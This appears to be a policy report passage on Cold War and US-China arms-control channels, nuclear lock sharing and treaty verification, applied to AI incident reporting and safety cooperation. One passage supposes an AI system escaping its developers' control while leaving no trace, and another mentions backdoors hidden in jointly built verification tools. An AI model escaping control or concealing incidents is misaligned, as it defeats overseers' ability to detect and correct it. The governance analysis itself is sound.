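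The convention lets governments choose whether to report two kinds of accident. The first is an accident with nuclear weapons, which a country "may" report. The five states that then openly had nuclear weapons promised to report such accidents voluntarily. The second is an accident that the government believes will not matter to other countries. The convention sets no radiation level for deciding this, so the government that had the accident decides, even though it has the strongest reason to play it down.

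A more recent case shows how wide this discretion is. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that it had nothing to report even if the plant had been the source.

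In both cases other countries discovered the release with their own instruments. Radioactive material drifts across borders, where any well-equipped state can measure it, so a government has some reason to admit an accident before others find it. An AI system that escapes its developers' control may leave no comparable trace, especially if it stays on one company's computers. Compliance with a duty to report AI accidents would then depend much more on honesty, or on staff who are free to speak.

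### Why Beijing has left the phone unanswered

The United States considered offering China a hotline in 1971, but the two governments did not agree on one until 1998. That year they also signed a military agreement to consult on safety at sea, and they added a direct line between their defence ministries in 2008.

Lines of communication with China have repeatedly failed when the Americans most wanted them. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For hours, Chinese officials did not answer calls from the American embassy. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that when Washington used the hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room. In August 2022 Beijing suspended several kinds of military talks after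 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In November 2023 the two presidents agreed to resume military contacts.

China distrusts crisis lines and safety rules mainly because it does not want American ships and planes near its coast at all. Chinese officials have argued that such measures make American patrols less risky and therefore encourage them, as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver. In this view, some danger is useful because it makes the Americans more careful. By contrast, the Soviet Union and the United States both sent their fleets all over the world and followed each other's ships, so both gained from safer encounters.

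Beijing also treats military talks as a benefit of good relations and can withdraw them to show displeasure, while Washington wants them most when relations are bad. Chinese commanders may be unable to answer a hotline call. The armed forces belong to the Communist Party, and an officer who answers before the leadership has settled its position takes a personal risk.

More agreements may not solve this. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that China and the United States already have understandings with the same mechanisms as the American agreement with Russia. A critic in UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* adds that such an agreement would not cover the coast guard vessels and fishing trawlers that China often uses to confront other ships. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line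 in September 2026. The criticism about coast guard vessels and trawlers applies less to this line, but Beijing could still leave it unanswered during a quarrel about Taiwan or chips.

### Whether a channel that limits nothing is worth having

Sceptics argue that rivals agree to such channels because doing so requires no sacrifice and places no constraints on them. There is good evidence for this view in the cases. The hotline went unused before the 1967 war, and Beijing refused calls when it was angry. By Coe and Vaynman's test, channels expose few secrets, but a government that fails to send a warning also loses little, so the agreement gives it only a weak reason to be honest.

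One argument for these channels is that they build routines that later agreements need. After 1987, the two risk reduction centres began handling notices for one treaty after another, including notices of inspections under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and data under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. START I also made launch notices more detailed by requiring each side to include the radio frequencies on which a test missile would broadcast its flight data. From 1990, under the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), each side also announced one large exercise of its strategic forces a year, at least 14 days ahead.

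This supports a modest version of the reply. The centres opened in April 1988, four months after the two leaders signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, so they cannot have brought about the treaty, though they made it easier to carry out. The hotline did not quickly lead to much else either. In 1984 Schelling, who had helped promote the idea in the 1950s, complained that few other measures for calming crises had followed.

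The broader claim that communication kept the peace is also hard to test. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that communication, decision times measured in hours, and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines all helped stop smaller wars from becoming a superpower war. Nobody can say how much each contributed. A hotline for AI incidents might have less time to work, since software can spread or attack much faster than armies move.

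Channels that officials used regularly and for narrow purposes have the better record. Officials send a notice with fixed contents for a missile launch and discuss a near-collision at the next naval review, so they have little to decide. An emergency hotline, or a duty to report accidents that a government considers serious, requires a political decision just when admitting a problem is most awkward.

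Requiring little of either side can also help a channel survive. When Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, it ended the treaty's inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026. The 1988 agreement has no expiry date. Either side can leave it with a year's notice but would gain little by doing so, since its missile tests could then be mistaken for attacks.

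## How the United States shared nuclear locks with the Soviet Union

In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about a lock that stops people from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission, even though the lock would protect weapons aimed at American cities. This went further than notifying a rival of a launch, because it shared information about a technology. Governments may face the same choice about whether to share methods for keeping AI systems under control.

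### What the locks do

A *permissive action link*, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It blocks one of the arming steps until someone enters the right code. The national leadership holds the code, so thieves, terrorists or officers acting without orders could not use the weapon even if they had it. PALs do not prevent every kind of accident. Designers guard against some others with *one-point safety*, which means that a weapon will produce no significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off by accident at a single point.

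The United States developed PALs mainly because of its weapons in Europe, some of which it had placed with allied forces under light American guard. The Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew, who had toured the bases, was among those who pressed for locks. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy PALs for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether held by American or allied troops. His order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), also covered weapons the United States had not yet sent.

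A rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted, so the United States benefited if Soviet weapons had locks too. Sharing the locks also seemed to give the Soviet Union little military advantage, since they do not make a warhead more powerful or a missile more accurate.

### What Washington told Moscow

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this case and several later ones in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on his work, report that the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), its nuclear locks, with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. One public route was a speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, in which the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks at an arms control conference at the University of Michigan. The speech required no negotiation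 or Soviet visits to American weapons plants.

Early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons themselves. Soviet engineers could build their own version from the idea, without trusting an American device or showing the Americans a Soviet warhead. The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its weapons. It is hard to tell how much the American information contributed, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons for tightly controlling their officers.

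Sharing the idea also avoided the problem of cheating. The Soviet Union had made no promise that it could break, and a government that has a good lock usually wants to use it.

### China's requests

China asked for similar help twenty years later. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes the request in an account published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). In 1982 Agnew, by then retired as head of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts gave him free access and asked many questions about American weapons, most of which he did not answer. They also asked for help with PALs, and he took the request home. The Department of Energy, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very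 short-sighted.

The legal argument was weak, and Ding also discounts it in China's case. The treaty bars nuclear powers from helping other countries make nuclear weapons, but China counts as a nuclear power because it tested a weapon in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. The treaty also bars transferring nuclear weapons to anyone, but that ban doesn't cover locks.

By 1994 Chinese weapons scientists were interested in working with Los Alamos on safety, and they seemed to need the help. Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China relied on careful procedures to prevent accidents and had apparently not designed its warheads to be one-point safe. They also thought Russia might already have helped China with PALs, in which case the American refusal had not kept the technology from China.

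Hecker recommended cooperation on weapons safety, among other subjects, but the State Department confined the programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and safeguarding nuclear material. Officials from six government bodies oversaw the contacts. The two countries held workshops and, in June 1998, demonstrated a system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing. Meanwhile, Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

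The programme collapsed in 1999, after a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs. The committee's evidence included information that a Chinese informant had brought to the CIA in Taiwan in 1995. The joint projects began in 1997, so they cannot have been the source of that leak, though earlier visits might have been. Hecker had promoted the exchanges and is not a neutral witness, but he also reports a reason for caution on both sides. Three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 were associated with intelligence analysis.

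Later cooperation on protecting nuclear material also depended on politics. In 2016 the United States and China opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. According to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), strategic competition has since derailed official contacts, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

### Why Pakistan did not get the locks

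After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that militants might seize Pakistani nuclear weapons. By 2007 the United States had reportedly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect them, but it withheld PALs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a more serious obstacle here, because Pakistan first tested a weapon in 1998 and does not count as a nuclear power under it. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that disabled the weapon.

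*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, explains that American officials also feared the locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, because it would have firmer control over launches. This might have raised the overall risk.

### Guarding Russia's nuclear material

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left Russia with a huge stock of plutonium and enriched uranium and little money to guard it. Congress paid for help through the Nunn-Lugar programme. At the same time, the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories began working directly with Russia's nuclear weapons institutes.

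This required much closer contact than sharing the idea of a lock. To protect a building that holds plutonium, specialists have to know what forms the material takes, where it moves and who handles it. They install detectors at the doors, put seals on containers and set up an inventory that will show if anything is missing. American and Russian scientists did this together at sites that had been secret a few years earlier. Russia still set limits and kept the programme out of its main warhead assembly plants.

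The work lasted about twenty years. The main legal agreement behind Nunn-Lugar expired in June 2013, and a narrower one replaced it. In December 2014, nine months after annexing Crimea, Russia told the United States that it would no longer accept help protecting nuclear material at most of its sites. The equipment stayed in place, but the Americans lost most of their ability to check whether anyone was maintaining it.

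### How well complexity and trust explain the decisions

Ding's explanation, as Hatz summarises it, is based on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. A state can share a simple device by describing it. Sharing a complex one requires specialists from both sides to work closely together, which risks exposing each side's sensitive information. The two sides will take that risk only if earlier contact has built a high degree of trust.

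| Case | What the help involved | Earlier contact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea and basic design of a lock | Little between weapons scientists | Shared |
| China, 1980s and 1990s | Help with locks and weapons safety | Growing, with visits in both directions | Refused |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Help with locks | Little | Refused |
| Russia, 1990s | Joint work inside nuclear sites | New but intensive | Shared until 2014 |

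The complexity of the locks explains the Soviet case well. Relations were very poor in the autumn of 1962, but sharing the basic idea in McNaughton's speech required almost no trust. By the 1980s, PALs were more sophisticated and more deeply embedded in the weapon, so advice about them could reveal more about the weapon's design. China could also have read the speech, so it presumably wanted more than the basic idea.

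The effect of trust is harder to test. RAND argues that a history of contact between experts helped cooperation with the Soviet Union, and that a lack of such contact hindered it with China and Pakistan. This explanation fits Pakistan better than China. Chinese weapons scientists visited Los Alamos in 1988 and 1994, and Americans visited Lop Nur in 1982 and 1990. The scientists came to trust one another, but most officials in Washington worried about Chinese spying and about China's possible links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Contact between experts does not help much if the officials who must approve the work remain suspicious.

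Russia also differed from China in ways that have little to do with trust. It needed money, and Washington saw loose Russian plutonium as an urgent danger to the United States. Ding's explanation, which rests on complexity and trust, also leaves out another reason for refusing to share locks with Pakistan, the fear that they would make it bolder. With so few cases, it is also easy to infer how much trust existed from the cooperation that trust is meant to explain. The strongest part of Ding's explanation is the claim that simple ideas can pass between enemies even when relations are terrible.

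Ding applies this to proposals for "permissive action links for AI". An official could use a speech to share a rule requiring two people to approve any copying of a model's weights. A lock inside an AI chip would be much harder to share, because engineers would have to know how the chip works and might discover its weaknesses.

### AI safety techniques that also strengthen a rival

A nuclear lock does not make a bomb more powerful, but many AI safety techniques also make AI systems more capable or more useful. A government that shares such a technique may therefore help its rival catch up. RAND gives three examples of techniques that create this problem, each in a different way.

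In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. A developer can use this to teach a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. The same method makes the model better at following instructions, and it works whatever the raters' values are. RAND notes that it can steer a model towards freedom and equality or towards Chinese Communist Party ideology. It is a poor example of a secret, though, because American and British laboratories published it in 2017 and Chinese companies already use it. That leaves the question of what to do about improvements that nobody has published.

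*Dangerous-capability tests* measure whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. A developer who wants a model that can do this could train it on the same tasks and use the score to track progress. Testers also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, so that they do not underestimate it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and that developers now build this into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. When a test measures whether a model can help with nuclear or biological weapons, its questions may also reveal sensitive information about those weapons.

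*Interpretability research* studies the calculations inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. It might one day provide evidence that a system is safe for its intended use, but it has also given engineers ideas for more efficient models. In 2022, for example, the designers of the H3 language-model architecture tested their ideas on a task taken from interpretability research on how models continue repeated patterns. Efficient designs are especially valuable to developers short of computing power, so sharing this research could weaken the effect of American controls on chip exports to China.

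RAND accepts that there is some truth in the objection that China's researchers will discover most of these things anyway, but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. This reply is somewhat persuasive because the whole American lead is only a matter of months. It does not apply to methods that are already public.

### Which research rivals could share

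Bucknall and colleagues look at the problem by type of research. They identify four risks of cooperation:

- It could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help one side to catch up with the other.
- It could expose secrets about other important technology, such as the weak points of a power grid.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a *backdoor*, a secret way into a shared system.

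They then compare four areas of research. *Verification methods* confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much compute went into training it. *Protocols* are agreed procedures, including standards for reporting accidents. *Infrastructure* means shared tools and computers. *Evaluations* test what models can do.

| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
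|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification methods** | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if the checks cover facts both sides know | Possible, especially about chips and data centres | Possible through hidden backdoors |
| **Protocols** | Unlikely if they codify existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive subjects | No direct access to systems, but a state may bend standards to its advantage |
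| **Infrastructure** | Possible because the tools have many uses | Less likely because all partners can use it and watch each other | Possible if it builds on national systems | Substantial, through misuse or tampering |
| **Evaluations** | Mostly indirect | Possible through methods that bring out a model's best performance | High for cyber weapons, low for bias | Depends on how much access joint tests require |

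Verification methods and protocols are the best suited to cooperation, mainly because neither has to produce new knowledge about how to build AI. An evaluation, by contrast, may uncover an ability that neither side knew about.

Verification research has risks too, because a partner could hide a flaw in a jointly designed tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw. But each side is also more likely to trust a tool that its own experts helped build, which is partly why American and Soviet scientists worked together on measuring nuclear tests in 1988.

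Protocols can follow the PAL example quite closely. Two states could agree on standards for protecting model weights without showing each other the weights or revealing how individual companies defend them. Countries have similarly developed common encryption standards through the International Organization for Standardization while keeping their own implementations. The two states could also agree on what counts as an AI incident and what a report should contain. An incident channel would need these definitions to avoid the wide discretion over reporting that the 1971 and 1986 nuclear agreements left to governments.

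Bucknall and colleagues assessed only the risks of the four areas and did not compare their benefits, so a safe area is not necessarily a useful one. They also did not rule out work on evaluations, which matters for the exchange on model testing that Washington and Beijing have planned. Tests for false or biased answers reveal little sensitive information, but the two governments have more reason to worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and tests for those dangers reveal the most.

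RAND, by contrast, thinks it may be safer to avoid technical subjects and discuss how to manage risks, which capabilities should count as red lines that call for special concern, and how to run a safety institute. The United States might even learn more than it shares. All three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting, and American officials had less experience with it.

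The two positions agree on protocols and differ mainly on verification. RAND's advice is sensible for a first round of talks because it avoids the most sensitive details. It would not be enough for a limit on AI development, because each side would need technical ways to check that the other was complying. If neither side works on those methods until it wants an agreement, the agreement may be delayed for years.

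### Whether better controls invite bolder use

RAND compares safety technology to seat belts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. A Chinese general who would not trust today's AI with a weapon might trust a version with better controls. That would make China a stronger military rival, and a system that was only slightly safer might still cause an accident or start a crisis.

The overall effect depends on how much use increases. If a new control halves the chance that any one AI system will cause an accident, but an army then deploys three times as many systems, it should expect 50% more accidents than before. These numbers are invented, but Stafford and colleagues reached a similar result in a mathematical model of a technology race, according to Hatz. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner.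 They also found that closely matched competitors were particularly dangerous, which fairly describes the United States and China.

The history of PALs gives the worry some support. Kennedy ordered locks for weapons that the United States had not yet sent to Europe, and the American stockpile there grew to about 7,000 weapons by the end of the 1960s. NATO had other reasons for the build-up, above all its fear of the Soviet army, but locks probably made the build-up easier to accept. Even so, few people would argue that those weapons should have had no locks.

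Pakistan is a weaker precedent, because the United States withheld the locks and nobody knows what Pakistan would have done with them. Withholding safety technology also does not guarantee restraint. China built up its arsenal without American PALs, and a government that fears falling behind in AI may deploy systems whether or not they are safe. The case for withholding is strongest for techniques that would make a military system reliable enough to use in a crisis. It is much weaker for a standard on protecting model weights, which makes a model harder to steal but no more useful in combat.

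## How Washington and Moscow checked each other's tests and missiles

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. Each government wanted evidence that the other was keeping to the limit. Both said they would observe it from 1976, but the treaty did not come into force until 1990. For much of that time American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding it, mainly because it is hard to judge the size of an explosion through thousands of kilometres of rock.

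### One magnitude, two yields

An underground explosion shakes the ground like an earthquake, and distant seismometers record its magnitude. Seismologists then estimate its *yield*, the energy it released, with a formula:

m = a + b log10(Y)

Here m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The numbers a and b come from past explosions of known size. Turned round, the formula gives the yield:

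Y = 10^((m − a)/b)

The difficulty is that a and b vary from place to place. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published values for the main American and Soviet test sites, which produce very different yields from the same magnitude:

| Test site | a | b | Yield at magnitude 6.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 464 kilotons |
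| Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan | 4.45 | 0.75 | 149 kilotons |

The Nevada formula gives (6.08 − 3.92)/0.81, or about 2.67, and 10 to that power is 464 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula gives (6.08 − 4.45)/0.75, or about 2.17, which corresponds to 149 kilotons. Anyone who used the Nevada formula for a Soviet test just inside the 150-kiloton limit would therefore estimate about three times its actual yield.

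This happens because the upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy of *P waves*, the fast pressure waves that seismologists use to measure this kind of magnitude, while the old, cold rock under Kazakhstan lets them through. American analysts corrected for this but disagreed about how large the correction should be. As Evernden and Marsh (1987) explained, the United States had published the yields of enough of its own tests to calibrate the Nevada formula accurately. The Soviet Union had not done the same.

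Even the right formula leaves some doubt about a test's yield. With the Semipalatinsk values, an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimate by about 36%, so a legal test of 149 kilotons could look like one of 203. A country that often tests close to the limit will appear to break it from time to time. The negotiators foresaw this and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

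From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. But surface waves, which are less affected by the difference in the mantle, showed that the seven largest Soviet tests at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1982 had almost identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons. One would expect this pattern from a country that tested up to the limit but did not exceed it.

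The same misunderstanding had already caused trouble in 1960. Soviet negotiators reported that 660 tons of conventional explosive had produced as strong a signal as a 5-kiloton nuclear test would have in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to believe it because the Soviets had supplied no confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues note that the claim makes sense now that the difference between the two sites is known. The Soviet negotiators had probably told the truth, but without those details the Americans could not check it.

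### American instruments in Kazakhstan

Private scientists were the first to get instruments close to the Soviet test site. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that each side would set up seismic stations near the other's test site. By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk site. The Soviet Union had paused testing, and when it resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the tests.

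They could still study how well the rock carried signals. In September 1987 the two sides set off three chemical explosions in Kazakhstan. According to Khalturin and colleagues, two 9-ton charges registered magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1. The Nevada formula would have predicted about 2.3, although nobody had fitted it to charges that small. The third charge was 20 tons, but it blew out of the ground and registered only 2.7, so a seismologist who did not know about the blowout would have thought it the smallest.

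The project could not measure a Soviet nuclear test, so it could not settle the argument about the 150-kiloton limit. But it showed that Soviet officials would let foreigners run sensitive instruments in a region long closed to them. The Reagan administration, which took no part in the project, wanted a different kind of measurement.

Its preferred method requires an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface send pulses down the cable and time their return, which shows how much cable is left at each instant. The faster the shock wave spreads, the larger the yield. This avoids the problem of the mantle, but the visitors have to work right beside the bomb, and their cable might pick up signals that reveal something about the bomb's design.

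In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The American test took place in Nevada on 17 August and the Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Teams from both countries used cables to measure both explosions. They also compared seismic records and exchanged data on five earlier tests at each site.

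The experiment gave the Americans a directly measured yield for a Soviet test to check the Semipalatinsk formula against. A later seismic estimate put that explosion at about 112 kilotons. Seismology was improving too. Ringdal (1989) compared Norwegian recordings with the yields the Soviet side had by then released, and found that *Lg waves*, which travel through the crust, could give very accurate estimates. He also found that P-wave readings differed between the north-east and south-west of one Soviet testing area, so even a single site could need more than one correction. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) estimated yields for 96 explosions in that area by combining P-wave magnitudes with two other measures.

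Many seismologists thought distant instruments were already good enough, and some critics suspected that the administration insisted on cables to delay talks on a complete test ban. The experiment probably mattered more politically than scientifically, because officials who had said they could not ratify the treaty without direct measurements now had a method both countries had tried.

In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could use cables at the site and record at three seismic stations in the testing country. For tests above 35 kilotons, the other side's inspectors could examine the rock. The rules also let the host fit a device that stopped the cables from collecting weapons secrets. The treaty took effect that December, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test, so American teams never used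 their rights at a Soviet explosion.

### Inspecting missiles

The first limits on long-range missiles, agreed in 1972, relied entirely on national technical means, such as satellites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the Soviet Union had rejected inspections because it feared espionage. Satellites were good at counting silos and submarines, which are large and hard to move. They were much worse at counting missiles on trucks, and they could not show how many warheads a missile carried.

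Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the Soviet objection to on-site inspections in the 1980s. The Reagan administration had proposed inspections at any suspicious site, but it backed away when Moscow seemed ready to agree, because Soviet inspectors could then have demanded to enter American weapons plants and intelligence facilities. Each government wanted to inspect more of the other's sites than it would open of its own, so they agreed to inspect only declared sites and relied on satellites and spies to look for secret ones.

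Three treaties used this approach. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned a class of missiles, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them by 1991. START I and New START reduced long-range weapons.

| | INF Treaty | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1988–2019 | 1994–2009 | 2011–2026 |
| **Main limit** | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers |
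| **Inspections allowed to each side per year** | 20 at first, later 15 and then 10, ending in 2001 | Up to 28 | Up to 18 |
| **Monitoring at factory gates** | Until 2001 | Yes | No |
| **How warheads counted** | Not limited separately | Mostly a fixed number for each type of missile | Actual number on each missile |

Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, then updated it twice a year and sent notices of important changes in between. These details made cheating easier to recognise. If Russia declared 30 missiles at a base and inspectors found 31, they would not have to guess what anyone intended. A satellite image showing a missile outside the declared places would also be suspicious.

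Numbers on the missiles made the lists harder to falsify. Under New START, every long-range missile and heavy bomber had a *unique identifier*, such as a serial number, which inspectors could check against the list. Without these identifiers, a country could show the same missile at two bases or replace one that it had supposedly destroyed.

The INF Treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants, to keep the other from hiding newly built missiles. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, in the Urals region, and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. Inspectors could not enter the plant, but they could check any vehicle leaving it that was big enough to carry a banned missile, and they could have a missile's canister opened a few times a year. At Votkinsk, the Americans also used an X-ray machine to look inside railway cars. In March 1990 the two sides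 disagreed about how to operate it, and the Soviets sent out several missiles unscanned before the two sides agreed on a procedure. START I kept monitors at a few plants, but New START dropped them, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful.

Inspectors could also visit missiles already at their bases at short notice. They named the base only after landing in the country, and the host then had to stop moving missiles there. Under New START, ten of the 18 annual inspections were at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads.

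That may not seem like much, but random checks add up. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on a fraction f of its missiles. The chance that n random checks would find at least one of them is:

p = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a country put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, ten checks would have a 65% chance of catching it, and 30 checks over three years would have a 96% chance. These figures assume that all the missiles are at declared bases and that the country cannot remove the extra warheads before the inspectors arrive, which is why the short notice matters.

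Before the inspectors looked, the host took off the nose of the missile and covered each object inside, so they never saw a bare warhead. The inspectors counted the covered objects. If the host said an object was not a nuclear weapon, they could hold a neutron detector near it. Plutonium gives off neutrons, so a reading well above the natural background would show the host was lying. The detector did not measure the energies of the radiation, which might have revealed how the warhead worked.

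Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had used neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, as Fujimoto and Benz describe, but the SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one. Inspectors could detect this difference by taking neutron readings along the closed canister.

Other rules guarded against spying. The host examined the visitors' equipment on arrival and sent escorts with them everywhere. Under START I, a country could suspend almost all the checks in a crisis if it needed to scatter its missiles and bombers to protect them from attack. Politics also affected what the governments shared. Baker cites Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, as saying that exchanges of flight-test data were no longer needed to confirm compliance. The treaty included them anyway, partly because some senators thought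 they had been central to the success of START I.

By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged more than 25,000 notices, nearly six a day. The treaty allowed them a combined 36 inspections a year, so they had used almost all of them before the pandemic halted inspections in 2020. They did this without running a joint weapons programme or letting inspectors visit the laboratories that designed the warheads.

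### How well the checks worked

Baker looked at how often monitoring had missed serious violations and found no known major failures under the INF Treaty, START I or New START. Neither country is widely believed to have tried the worst violation, which was to keep far more long-range weapons than it was allowed. This is encouraging, but it also means the inspections were never tested against such a violation. They may have deterred cheating, or perhaps neither country wanted to cheat.

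The only accusation of a serious secret violation came in 2014, when the United States said that Russia had tested a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty. Russia denied it. According to American intelligence, development had begun in about 2009 and testing continued until about 2015 or 2016. In 2019, American officials reportedly said that Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the number of intermediate-range missiles the Soviet Union had before the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was good enough, since it found the missile before Russia gained a substantial advantage from it.

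INF inspections had ended in 2001, so the Americans had to rely on intelligence, and the case is not evidence that inspections work. It is unknown whether inspectors would have found the missile sooner. Detection also did not make Russia give up the missile. The two governments argued for five years, and then the United States left the treaty in August 2019. In terms of the earlier test, the chance of detection, p, was high enough, but the penalty for being caught, L, was too low.

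Test bans have a similar record. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit nuclear explosions of any size. It has never taken effect, but the organisation set up to implement it runs a worldwide network of sensors and spent about $100 million on verification in 2020. The network detected all six known North Korean tests. Baker found no clear, prominent case of a country violating a test ban. The most likely exception is the Vela incident, a suspected explosion in 1979, long before the network existed.

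Detectable chemical blasts are about a hundred times rarer than had been forecast, according to Khalturin and colleagues, so mining is less likely to hide the signals from small nuclear tests than some had feared. Countries use millions of tons of chemical explosives every year, and the standard formula suggested that seismologists would have to sort through several small blasts an hour. The real number is lower because miners usually fire many small charges one after another, which produces a much weaker signal than one large charge of the same total weight.

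Very small nuclear tests are still hard to detect. Ringdal's work suggested that a Norwegian station could detect a 0.1-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk, more than 4,000 kilometres away, if the bomb was packed tightly in rock. An explosion in a large underground cavity produces much weaker seismic waves. In 2019 the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency said that Russia was probably carrying out very small tests despite its promise to carry out none. Russia denied this too, and the public evidence is not enough to show who is right.

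More generally, Baker's review can only count violations that became public. Baker thinks most successful weapons programmes become known, since countries want their enemies to fear their weapons and new leaders sometimes reveal what old ones hid. But that argument is weaker for breaches of a treaty limit than for a first bomb, because a country gains little prestige by announcing a few hundred more warheads than it promised. Baker also finds a poorer record for early safeguards on civilian nuclear material, which repeatedly missed secret facilities.

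### How the inspections ended

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The two governments extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, but inspections did not resume. In August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, Russia formally barred American inspectors from its bases. It complained that Western sanctions and travel restrictions made it hard for Russian inspectors to reach the United States. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits.

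Putin gave a reason that closely fits Coe and Vaynman's theory. Ukrainian drones had struck Russian bomber bases in December 2022, and he accused the West of helping Ukraine attack the kind of base that American inspectors wanted to visit. The inspection procedures had not changed, but what an inspector learned at such a base might now be useful to a country at war with Russia, so in Coe and Vaynman's terms, S had risen. This cannot be the full explanation, because Russia had closed its bases to inspectors four months before those attacks. Russia probably also hoped to use the treaty to put pressure on Washington over Ukraine.

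American interest in the treaty was fading as well. New START did not limit Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which it has many more than the United States, and did not include China. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year after the treaty expired. NTI reports that Donald Trump at first said this sounded "like a good idea", but told the *New York Times* in January 2026 that if the treaty expired, it expired, and he would make a better one. The treaty ended on 5 February without a formal American reply to Putin's offer.

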